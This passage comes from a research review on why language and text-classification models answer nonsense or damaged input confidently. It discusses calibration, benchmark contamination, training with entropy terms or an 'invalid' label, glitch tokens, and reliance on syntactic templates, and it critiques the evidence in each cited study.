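Sagawa and colleagues' result depends on giving rare groups extra weight in training. Without it, worst-group error was high at every model size. Pretrained language models also behave differently. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that larger pretrained models did steadily better on the worst group in MNLI. *AGRO* (2022) found that size raised both average and worst-group accuracy on MNLI but left the gap between them unchanged.

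Bayat and colleagues also tried a remedy on MultiNLI. They predicted each example's label using models that had not seen that example, then trained the main model with more emphasis on the examples where those predictions were wrong. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 67.9% to 74.6%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 79.4%. This fits their account, but any method that emphasises exceptions might have a similar effect, whether or not the original model had memorised them.

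### Making the probabilities more extreme

The usual training loss for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.04 when p is 0.96 and 0.001 when p is 0.999. A network that already labels every training example correctly can therefore lower its loss by multiplying all its scores by the same number greater than 1, which raises p.

This would also affect meaningless text. Suppose such a text gets scores of 1, 0 and 0, which give the top label a probability of 0.58. If longer training multiplies the scores by four, the top label stays the same but its probability rises to 0.96.

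*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this kind of overfitting in a network that sorts pictures into 100 classes. Late in training, the network's loss on test pictures rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The table uses those error rates with invented probabilities to show how both can happen at once.

| Stage of training | Right answers out of 100 | Probability of the correct label when right | Probability of the correct label when wrong | Average loss |
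|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 71 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Later | 73 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 1.44 |

The later network makes fewer mistakes, but each one costs much more because the network is so confident in the wrong label.

To test whether this explains the answers to nonsense, Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on copies of the SQuAD model from every epoch (one pass through the training data). The earlier copies gave similar results. This also counts against memorisation, since the earliest copies had seen each training example very few times.

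The test suggests that late training isn't why answers stay the same when words are deleted, but Feng and colleagues give no figures for it, and it covers only one model. It is weaker evidence about confidence. Input reduction continues for as long as the answer doesn't change, and scaling up all the scores by the same factor raises confidence without changing the answer, so confidence may still have grown in the way Guo and colleagues describe.

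### Does better calibration help?

If overconfidence were the whole problem, correcting it should help. In a perfectly calibrated model, 80 of every 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Researchers usually measure the departure from this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the differences in proportion to the number of answers:

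$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. One bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 54 (90%) are right. The other has 40 with an average confidence of 0.75, of which 26 (65%) are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Gupta and colleagues tried three ways of reducing this error in RoBERTa. Label smoothing trains the model towards a probability below 1 for the correct label. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already labels correctly with high confidence. After training, temperature scaling divides all the model's scores by one number, which researchers choose using held-out examples.

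| Method | Accuracy on intact MNLI | Calibration error | Agreement, reordered text | Agreement, edits by importance | Agreement, translation program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.11 | 82.4% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Label smoothing | 86.9% | 0.06 | 81.9% | 59.5% | 56.3% |
| Focal loss | 87.0% | 0.05 | 80.4% | 60.3% | 56.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 87.3% | 0.09 | 81.5% | 59.2% | 57.0% |

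(The figures for edits by importance seem to leave out the transformation that copies a single word.)

Label smoothing and focal loss roughly halved the calibration error, yet agreement fell by two percentage points at most and stayed far above chance.

The result for temperature scaling is less informative. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, which can't change which score is largest, so agreement should not have changed. The small differences in the table must have another source, such as a separate training run. The method also worked unusually poorly here, whereas Guo and colleagues used it to cut an older network's calibration error on film reviews from 6.6% to 1.8%.

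A better test of temperature scaling would measure confidence on damaged text. Gupta and colleagues did something close to this by rejecting any input whose scaled probability fell below a cut-off. On MNLI, this caught 58% of the damaged texts, but it also rejected some intact ones, which lowered accuracy on intact texts to 83.4%. The scaled probabilities therefore helped to distinguish damaged texts from intact ones, but not reliably.

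Calibration on normal text may not carry over to nonsense. Suppose a typical sentence gets scores of 8, 0 and 0, and a shuffled one gets 7, 0 and 0. Dividing the scores by two lowers their top probabilities from 0.999 and 0.998 to 0.96 and 0.94. That may be right for typical sentences, if the model labels about 96% of them correctly, but the model is still almost as confident on the shuffled sentence. No single divisor can lower the shuffled sentence's top probability to 0.33 while keeping the typical sentence's at 0.96.

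Guo and colleagues state that the examples used for calibration must come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will later receive. Nonsense inputs come from a different distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier large comparison in which calibration got worse as the test data moved away from the training data. Feng and colleagues add that these calibration methods correct the overall match between confidence and accuracy, which need not reduce overconfidence on any particular input. Reducing overconfidence on nonsense may require training the model on nonsense, by rewarding uncertainty or adding an "invalid" label.

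### Calibrated models that rely on cues

Calibration error also doesn't depend on how a model reaches its answers. If a word predicts the correct label 90% of the time, a model that follows the word with a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but only as long as the word still predicts the label at that rate.

Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for such cases in five BERT-era models on eight classification tasks. Using the method of Du and colleagues, they counted an answer as based on a shortcut if any of its three most influential words was among the 5% of words most associated with that label. On AG News, which sorts news stories by topic, all five models had a calibration error of about 0.01, yet 92% to 97% of their answers counted as shortcut-based. One model classified a world news story about the United States seeking better relations with "oil-rich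 Venezuela" as business, apparently because of the word "oil".

These results show that a model can be well calibrated and still rely heavily on cues. Bihani and Rayz argue that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their figures only partly support this. On the grammar task CoLA, BERT had the lowest calibration error (0.11) and the largest share of shortcut answers (67%). On TREC, which sorts questions by type, it also had the largest share (97%), but by far the highest calibration error (0.39). Their definition of a shortcut is also broad. It includes "awesome" in "This is awesome!", which is a good reason to call a text positive.

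The AG News case is the worrying one for nonsense input. A developer who checked that model's calibration on ordinary stories would find almost nothing wrong, but its confidence might depend on a few words that would still be there if the story were scrambled.

### Fitting the benchmark

Developers can fit a model to a benchmark without training on it, for example by trying many versions and keeping the one with the best score. A more direct problem for models trained on web text is benchmark contamination, in which test questions or their answers appear in the training data. The argument from held-out examples then fails, because a model can do well on the test for the same reason that it does well on its training data.

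One way to look for contamination is to reword the questions, which should lower a model's accuracy much more if it has memorised them than if it knows the subject. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reworded about 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Across six models, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrases and to 54.5% when the new wording described key people or things without naming them.

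These drops are weak evidence of contamination. With so few questions, chance can move one model's score by about five points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the test. GPT-4o improved from 59% to 68% on the paraphrases, but it had written them itself. An indirect description can also make a question harder.

Rewording can also miss contamination. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of contamination by controlling which answers a model saw. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had an identifying code and four possible values. The correct value was chosen arbitrarily and recorded in a private list, so nobody could work it out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, each version on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared their accuracy on the same tasks.

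Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was almost as large on paraphrased tasks, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. When Singh also changed the structure of the data or the code, the gain was still 2.8 to 5.6 points. The models had learned which value belonged to which task, and rewording the tasks did not remove that association.

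These tasks are well formed, but they meet this report's definition of meaningless input because a reader has no grounds for choosing one of the four values over the others. Singh's experiment is therefore direct evidence that exposure can produce correct answers even when the text gives no basis for them.

### What contamination predicts for damaged prompts

A model that has memorised a question should be able to restore its missing words and then answer it. It should fail on similar questions written after its training, and models with different training data should perform differently. A cue inside the questions would help any model that had learned to use it, on both old and new questions.

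*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested these predictions with mathematics problems. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It added "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as the problem continues, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B invented a different question. The next table gives the results when the models received the first 60% of each problem. MATH-500 had been public for years, while the version of LiveMathBench used was new.

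| Model and benchmark | Restored the rest word for word | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen many of the MATH-500 problems. But a model can sometimes complete a question it has never seen if the beginning makes the end predictable. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often this happens, using problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, which took place after all seven tested models were released. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models restored the rest exactly in 6.2% of cases. The missing part was often a short request such as "Find m+n." Given only the first 60%, they never restored the rest exactly, so predictable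 endings can't explain Qwen's 54.6%.

Anand also used a looser, less reliable measure, which counted a completion as a sign of memorisation if it largely overlapped with the original. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems that had at most eight words missing, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. He then kept only completions that models from other families generally failed to produce. This left 11.4% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family.

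A model that can't recite a question may still be contaminated. One of the five, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was made by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet it restored only 2.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly. The further training may have removed the ability to recite the problems while leaving some of the benefit of having seen them. Anand presents this as a possibility, since nobody has measured the remaining benefit.

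Contamination can't explain the SQuAD model's answer to "did", because Feng and colleagues used validation questions that the model had not trained on. Contamination is a much more serious possibility when a chat model answers a damaged question from a public benchmark. Before attributing such an answer to a shortcut or to clues in the remaining text, researchers need to test whether the model still answers damaged versions of comparable questions written after its training.

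## Does training ever teach a model to doubt its input?

Ordinary classifier training does not teach a model to doubt its input, because every example has a valid label. When researchers add damaged text to the training data, models learn to reject it with little or no loss of accuracy. But these models often miss kinds of damage that were missing from their training data, and a model that rejects nonsense may still use its old shortcuts on normal text.

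### What the training loss leaves open

The training loss is an average of −log p over the training examples. One-word hypotheses such as "dancing" hardly ever appear among them, and shuffled ones don't appear at all. If two SNLI models give identical probabilities for every training example, they have the same loss, even if one gives each label 0.33 on a shuffled hypothesis and the other gives "contradiction" 0.99. The loss therefore doesn't favour the more cautious model. A network's response to nonsense is a by-product of its design and of what it learned from sensible text.

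Feng and colleagues explain that the model in the Super Bowl example stayed confident after they deleted "Broncos" because it had not been trained to lower its confidence on such input. The "neutral" label in SNLI doesn't provide that training, since it is for understandable hypotheses that the premise neither confirms nor contradicts, not for unreadable ones.

A model's confidence on nonsense is a by-product of training, and it could just as well be low. The lack of a training signal to doubt input explains why nothing prevents confident answers to nonsense, but something else must explain why they are so common.

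### Confidence far from the training data

One possible reason is mathematical. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. If someone takes an input x and keeps multiplying it by a larger number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score for label k is

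$$s_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed for that region. The gaps between the scores therefore grow in proportion to α. If the constants aₖ are zero, doubling the input turns scores of 4, 0 and 0 into 8, 0 and 0, which raises the top probability from 0.96 to 0.999, as in the earlier example. Tripling it gives 12, 0 and 0, and a probability of 0.99999. Hein and colleagues proved that for almost every starting input, the confidence gets as close to 1 as one likes. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because dividing the scores by two only means that the input has to be twice as far away.

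They checked the result on image classifiers by scaling up random noise until each network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network that reads handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on house numbers or photographs.

The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to language models. A language model looks up each token in a fixed table of vectors, so a user can choose different tokens but can't multiply the vector for "did" by ten. Models of the BERT family also normalise each vector by subtracting the average of its numbers and dividing by their spread. This removes differences in size, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). In the recurrent networks that Feng and colleagues tested, the outputs of each recurrent unit also stay between −1 and 1.

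A network can still be confident about meaningless input when its inputs have a limited range. Pixels have a limited range too, and when Hein and colleagues forced their enlarged noise images back into it, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. For text, the theorem gives no guarantee either way.

There is also evidence that unfamiliar input often makes networks less confident. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to drift towards the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data, so three equally common labels would get one third each. In the image networks studied, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later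 layers, so the output depended mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Those constants alone produced an output close to the best blind guess.

The pattern held for several kinds of image network and for DistilBERT on Amazon reviews. But the unfamiliar reviews were real, so the DistilBERT experiment did not test nonsense input. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the pattern, including inputs deliberately altered to mislead a network.

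This seems to conflict with RoBERTa's average confidence of about 95% on damaged MNLI text, but that text is probably still too familiar to lower the model's confidence. A shuffled hypothesis contains the same words as before and comes with an intact premise, so the features that the network learned to detect may still be there. Input reduction also searches for texts that preserve the model's answer, so its results are more like deliberately altered inputs than random noise. If this explanation is right, the model is confident because of what damaged text shares with normal text, and text less like the training data would tend to lower its confidence.

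### Teaching a model to be uncertain

If the lack of a training signal matters, adding one should change how a model responds to nonsense while leaving its other answers alone. Feng and colleagues tested this by first running input reduction on every training example and collecting the shortest versions. They then trained their existing models further to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

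Here f gives the model's probabilities. The first sum rewards the correct label on normal examples, as in ordinary training. The second rewards entropy, H = −Σ p log p, on the shortened examples x̃. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely. With three labels, probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 have an entropy of about 0.20, while three equal probabilities have an entropy of about 1.10. λ is the weight of the second sum and was only 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI.

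| Task | Words left, ordinary training | Words left, with entropy term | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.4% | 78.0% |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.6% | 61.5% |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The treatment barely reduced accuracy, and input reduction now stopped earlier. The Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence on the shortened version was 0.52 instead of 0.91. Crowd workers also did better on the new shortened questions. Their F1 score on SQuAD rose from 31.72 to 51.61, still far below the 80.58 they scored on full questions.

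The effect on SNLI was much weaker. "Dancing" became "two man dancing", which the model still labelled a contradiction with 0.72 confidence. The workers' accuracy rose by only three to five points on entailment and contradiction, and fell by two points on neutral.

Feng and colleagues also trained models on texts that they had shortened to the same lengths by deleting words at random. This neither improved accuracy nor lengthened the reduced examples, so the main result cannot be explained by the models merely learning to be unsure about short texts. The choice of nonsense also matters, perhaps because random deletion mostly produces texts on which a model is not badly overconfident, and training on those would change little.

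Hein and colleagues found something similar with images. They trained a network to classify photographs and to give all ten classes equal probability on noise. Its average confidence on new noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes. But when they searched close to each noise image for a variant the network was confident about, its average confidence was 0.985. Only a network trained on the results of such searches kept its confidence low, at 0.11.

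### Adding an "invalid" label

A more direct remedy is to train the model with an extra label for nonsense. Gupta and colleagues compared this with the confidence cut-off described earlier, and with a cut-off applied to a model trained with an entropy term like that of Feng and colleagues. The extra label and the entropy term both require damaged examples, which Gupta and colleagues made by applying their nine transformations to half of the training data. The table gives the share of damaged texts that each method caught, with accuracy on intact text in brackets.

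| Dataset | Accuracy without a remedy | Cut-off only | Entropy term and cut-off | "Invalid" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.3% | 58.0% (83.4%) | 89.2% (86.1%) | 97.1% (85.4%) |
| SNLI | 90.9% | 54.7% (88.0%) | 93.5% (89.7%) | 98.4% (90.9%) |
| Duplicate questions | 90.7% | 29.2% (90.3%) | 88.7% (90.3%) | 95.2% (90.1%) |
| Paraphrases | 89.5% | 36.8% (89.5%) | 99.4% (88.2%) | 99.8% (88.7%) |
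| Film reviews | 94.0% | 35.8% (90.4%) | 95.4% (92.7%) | 96.4% (92.8%) |

On every dataset, the extra label caught more damaged text than any other method. It lowered accuracy by about two points on MNLI and not at all on SNLI. The entropy term also reduced agreement to an average of 35%, which is near chance for three labels, while the calibration methods described earlier lowered it by two points at most. This is good evidence that the models could have learned to tell damaged text from normal text, and that ordinary training did nothing to make them use the difference.

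Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) used a simpler method in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*. They cut texts into pieces of one, two or three words, shuffled the pieces, and labelled the results "invalid". These made up half of the training examples. Three-word pieces make the task harder because they leave much of the grammar in place. For instance, "The old man walked slowly home" can become "walked slowly home the old man", which a reader can still understand.

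A BERT model trained this way on MNLI flagged between 94% and 99.6% of shuffled pairs, depending on the size of the pieces and which sentence was shuffled. It wrongly flagged about 1.3% of intact pairs. Two kinds of model trained the same way on DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning about numbers in a passage, flagged at least 94.6% of shuffled questions.

### New kinds of damage

Nearly all of these tests used the same kinds of damage that the models had been trained on. A useful filter must also catch nonsense that its developers had not foreseen. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by training models to reject one transformation and testing them on the others. The table shows the share of damaged texts that four of these models caught.

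| Trained to reject | Shuffled words | Half the words replaced | Half the words deleted | Translation program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | 99.6% | 49.5% | 32.9% | 52.3% |
| Half the words replaced | 49.2% | 99.1% | 19.3% | 65.2% |
| Half the words deleted | 94.4% | 82.9% | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Translation program | 21.3% | 76.6% | 58.6% | 98.6% |

Models trained to reject text with its words reordered in one way almost always rejected text reordered in other ways. A model trained on alphabetically sorted text rejected over 99% of shuffled and reversed text. Rejection did not carry over reliably between different types of damage, although training on deletions worked surprisingly well. The figures cover only damaged texts, so we can't tell from them whether the model trained on deletions also rejected more intact texts.

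The worst failure came from a model trained to reject pairs in which one text was a sorted copy of the other. It rejected essentially all new pairs of this kind, but only 68% of shuffled texts and fewer than 1% of texts with half their words deleted. It may have learned to label a pair invalid when the two texts contain exactly the same words, which would be another shortcut, applied to the new label instead of the old ones.

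The training carried over better to text from a new source than to a new kind of damage. The MNLI model trained by Al-Negheimish and colleagues also caught at least 93.9% of shuffled pairs from ANLI, the harder dataset, while flagging at most 1.3% of intact pairs.

With images, the learned doubt seems to carry over less when the new input resembles the training pictures. Training on searched noise lowered the average confidence of Hein and colleagues' photograph classifier from 0.80 to 0.26 on pictures of house numbers, but left it at 0.76 on photographs from a collection that was similar to the training pictures but had different categories.

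### What successful rejection proves

Training a model to reject nonsense may not change how it processes sensible text. The model could learn to detect damaged text but still use the same shortcut as before to answer inputs it doesn't flag.

HANS tests whether a model predicts "entailment" just because the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran it on BERT before and after training on shuffled text. Accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1% when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise but did not follow from it, and from 2.7% to 11.5% when that stretch was also a complete grammatical unit. These gains suggest that the training weakened the shortcut, but random guessing would score 50%, so the model still relied on it heavily.

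SWAG, the multiple-choice dataset about how a scene continues, gave a similar result. After training with an extra "is invalid" option, a model did little better than chance when the researchers shuffled the words in the possible endings and offered only the four usual choices. Shuffling the words in the sentence that sets the scene had little effect on its answers. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that a model can choose the right ending 60% of the time without that sentence, so the model trained with the extra option could keep ignoring it.

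They also tried separating the ability to recognise damage from the use of it. They trained BERT only to tell shuffled Wikipedia sentences from normal ones, then used this version of BERT in a model for DROP without an "invalid" option. The finished model still gave the same answers to shuffled questions as to normal ones. Recognising damage, or having once learned to, was not enough to change the answers. The model also needed training that linked damage to a different output. (Pham and colleagues had found a modest effect from a comparable first stage, so the result may depend on the task.)

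These experiments support the missing-signal explanation for one part of the puzzle, because supplying the signal reliably stops a model from giving confident labels to the nonsense it was trained on. But the cue that determined those labels can remain after this training, and a detector of shuffled words would find no error in a fluent question that lacks a crucial detail, such as "Where did the team practice for the Super Bowl?"

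### Doubt without examples of nonsense

Since developers can't list every kind of nonsense, it would help if a model learned caution from normal examples alone. Kang and colleagues showed one way of doing this with images. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 point for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is

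$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

A network with no information about an image should therefore predict −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. Predictions tend to drift towards such averages on unfamiliar images, so the network abstained more often as the images became stranger, though it had trained only on normal ones. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained. Abstaining is never the correct label for a training image, so a classifier learns to give it a probability near zero, and that probability stays near zero when predictions drift towards the average.

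An unused "none of these" output would not help by itself, because training must give the model a reason to choose it. That reason can come from examples of nonsense or from a penalty for wrong answers. The penalty depends on nonsense moving the model's predictions towards the average, but text classifiers are highly confident on shuffled sentences, which suggests that familiar words in the wrong order may not have this effect.

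### Tokens that training hardly touched

In all the cases so far, the model had been trained on the individual words but not on their combination. Sometimes the model has had almost no training on the token itself. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains how this happens. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before training the model, and often from different text. The program that builds it merges pieces that frequently appear side by side into longer tokens, so a string that one document repeats many times can become a token. In the StarCoder2 model, several long tokens came from a single file that repeated a line of dummy Latin. If the string is then rare or absent in the text used to train the model, its token stays in the vocabulary with little or no training.

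Most models have a separate table of vectors for the tokens they read. The training data change a token's vector only when that token appears in the input, so the vector for an absent token stays at its small starting value or shrinks towards zero because of the usual penalty on large weights. People call these absent tokens "glitch tokens". The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space.

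Land and Bartolo used the size of these vectors, or a related measure for models with a single shared table, to find candidate tokens. They then gave each model prompts that should make it repeat the candidate, and confirmed the candidate if the model gave it a probability below 1%. Typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary failed this test. They had training counts for the open model OLMo, where the measure closely followed how often each token had appeared.

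Two models with the same vocabulary show that the mismatch in data matters. GPT-NeoX, trained on the same data its developers used to build the vocabulary, had 10 confirmed tokens out of 993 candidates. OLMo, trained on other data, had 178.

OpenAI's models before GPT-4o often replaced such a token with an unrelated word and then could not tell the two apart, or they repeated themselves endlessly. Unlike in the other cases, the text is not meaningless for the task, since anyone can copy an odd string of letters. The failure does not always come from the input, because a token that is never the right next token in training also becomes very unlikely as output. A model might therefore register the token correctly and still be unable to write it.

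In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the input by changing only how the text was split into tokens. In their example, a model that received "fortawesome" as a single token described a game about building forts. When it received the same letters as several familiar tokens, it gave a relevant answer about a library of icons. Across ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, replacing tokens in this way repaired 85.1% of the faulty ones.

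Tang and colleagues define a fault much more broadly than Land and Bartolo do. They include any token that a model can't repeat, spell or count the characters of. On average, this covered 14.9% of the vocabulary, and many of these tokens may have had plenty of training. The 85.1% also depends on choosing the best of up to eight replacements for each token. On the three models where they only split each token into the two pieces it was built from, they repaired 38% to 44%. That is still a large share for a change that adds no information to the text, so for many of these tokens the fault lay in the vector the model received.

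## Do instruction-tuned models respond to sentence patterns instead of meaning?

Instruction-tuned models can respond to sentence patterns, but they rarely respond to the pattern alone. These are language models trained further on instructions paired with suitable answers. When researchers linked sentence patterns to particular kinds of answer during training, prompts with the wrong pattern often led the models to the wrong answer. The models also usually failed when random words filled the right pattern, so the answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is an exception.

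### Five versions of a prompt

Shaib and colleagues raise this question in their study of syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" share the template adverb, verb, name, verb. If a template is much more common in questions about places than in other questions, a model could learn to name a country whenever that template appears with a city.

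To test this, the researchers needed to know which template went with which subject in the training data. They took pairs of names, such as Paris and France, from a database of Wikipedia facts and gave each relation between names (country, occupation, genre and so on) its own template. They then trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples. In the test, a model received a sentence with the final name missing and had to supply it.

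The sentences only associate one name with another, because a phrase like "is located in" would have revealed that the answer was a place. The table shows the five versions for the "country" relation and the 13-billion-parameter model's share of correct answers, averaged over all relations. In the last column, the pair of names stayed the same but the prompt came from a relation in another subject area, such as the genre of a book or film.

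| Version | Example for the "country" relation | Relation's own template | Another area's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.93 | 0.56 |
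| Random words | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The first four versions share a template, while the paraphrase changes it but keeps the meaning. The smaller models' scores also fell sharply on exact prompts from another area, from 0.93 to 0.42 and from 0.92 to 0.51. The 13-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning fell from 0.94 to 0.37, so instruction tuning isn't the cause.

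### What the planted link shows

The model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.40 on wording that training had tied to a different relation. This is good evidence that it had learned to connect the form of a prompt with a relation. Unfamiliar wording can't explain the drop, since the model scored 0.84 on paraphrases that were also new to it. The contrast is weaker in the smallest model, which scored only 0.53 on paraphrases.

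It is less clear that the cue was the sequence of parts of speech, because random words in the right sequence did not work, while a paraphrase with a different sequence did. The model may have used particular words instead. The antonym prompt in the table keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the original, while the random-word prompt keeps only "to".

Shaib and colleagues take the high antonym score as a sign that syntax can override meaning, since the model treated antonyms almost exactly like synonyms. But in the table's example, the two reversals cancel out. If Paris lacks a detachment from something, it is still connected to it, so "France" is a reasonable answer. Another of their antonym prompts, "Common ignorance suggests that X rarely connects to Y", does reverse the meaning, so the score probably includes both real failures and reasonable answers.

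The name alone may also suggest the answer, because "France" is a likely word after "Paris" in almost any sentence. The name probably helped, since the model still got 40% of the exact prompts right with a template that pointed to another relation. But it can't be the whole explanation, because then the model would have done equally well with any template, and well with random words. Plausibly, the name brings up several candidates and the form of the prompt favours one of them. An antonym prompt keeps both influences. Giving the model the name alone would show how much the name contributes.

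The neutral wording also makes some of the errors look worse than they are. "Paris has a fundamental association with" could end in "France", "fashion" or "the Seine", and a model can learn only from its training that the sentence calls for a country. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter model was given a sentence linking Catalonia "with its corresponding" and wrote "province" instead of "Spain". This counted as an error, even though the template came from a relation about what type of thing something is. Given the United Kingdom and the "country" template, the model wrote "England" instead of "London". With random words, it sometimes just continued the sentence, ending "Fuzzy toasters sing that Massachusetts cheerfully evaporates within" with "days of its passage".

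*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) supports the basic finding with a second experiment. In its training data, question templates were correlated with an attribute of the people they were used to ask about, such as their profession. As the correlation grew stronger, the model's accuracy fell on people covered in its training data. A common method for detecting made-up answers, which uses the probability the model assigns to its own text, was almost perfect without the correlation but much less reliable when the correlation was strong.

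*The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports that language models can turn "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". Using sentence structure this way is not a fault in itself, but it becomes a problem when the structure outweighs words that point to a different answer.

### Telling the causes apart

A correct answer to a strange prompt can have several causes. Shaib and colleagues separate them by comparing a model's scores across the five versions. Each cause should produce its own profile:

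| What the model has learned | Scores in the familiar subject area | Scores with another area's template |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | High on exact, synonym and paraphrase; low on antonym and random words | The same |
| Which names go together | High on every version | High on every version |
| The exact prompts | High on exact wording only | Not needed for the diagnosis |
| Words linked to a subject | High on exact and synonym; low on antonym and random words | Low |
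| Templates linked to a subject | High on exact, synonym, antonym and random words | Low |

They also define a single quantity for each subject area d:

$$R(d) = \mathbb{E}\big[M(e \mid p^-)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[M(e \mid p^+)\big]$$

Here M(e | p) is the probability that the model gives the correct name e after prompt p. The prompts p⁺ (exact and synonym) keep both the meaning and the template, and the prompts p⁻ (antonym and random words) keep the template but break the meaning. The researchers infer that a model relies on templates if it does well on p⁺ and R is much higher with the familiar area's templates than with another area's.

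The 13-billion-parameter model is a good check on these tools because the researchers had planted the link. Its scores don't fit any profile, since its antonym score is high, as expected for a template cue, but its random-word score is low, as expected for a word cue. R has a related weakness. Calculated from accuracies instead of probabilities, with each version weighted equally, R is 0.53 + 0.94 = 1.47 with the relation's own template and 0.40 + 0.41 = 0.81 with another area's. About four-fifths of the difference comes from the prompts that make sense, so a model that relied on familiar words could also produce a large difference.

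### Tests on existing models

Shaib and colleagues then applied the method to models they had not trained. They used FlanV2, a collection of instruction data made by fitting examples from many tasks into fixed templates. One task was to label the sentiment of tweets from the Sentiment140 dataset. The researchers rewrote the instruction and left the tweet unchanged. Each cell lists the accuracy in the familiar area, then the accuracy outside it.

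| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.46, 0.33 | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.59, 0.24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.22 | 0.83, 0.56 | 0.50, 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00, 0.44 | 0.50, 0.44 | 0.25, 0.44 | 0.88, 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.14 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.57 |

Many scores fall, but the way the researchers defined the two areas makes this likely whatever the cause. They didn't know which templates each model had linked to which task, so they counted a template as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as unfamiliar if it answered wrongly. If a template is confusing, a model that fails on its exact wording will probably fail on a synonym too, and both failures will look like evidence of a link between template and subject.

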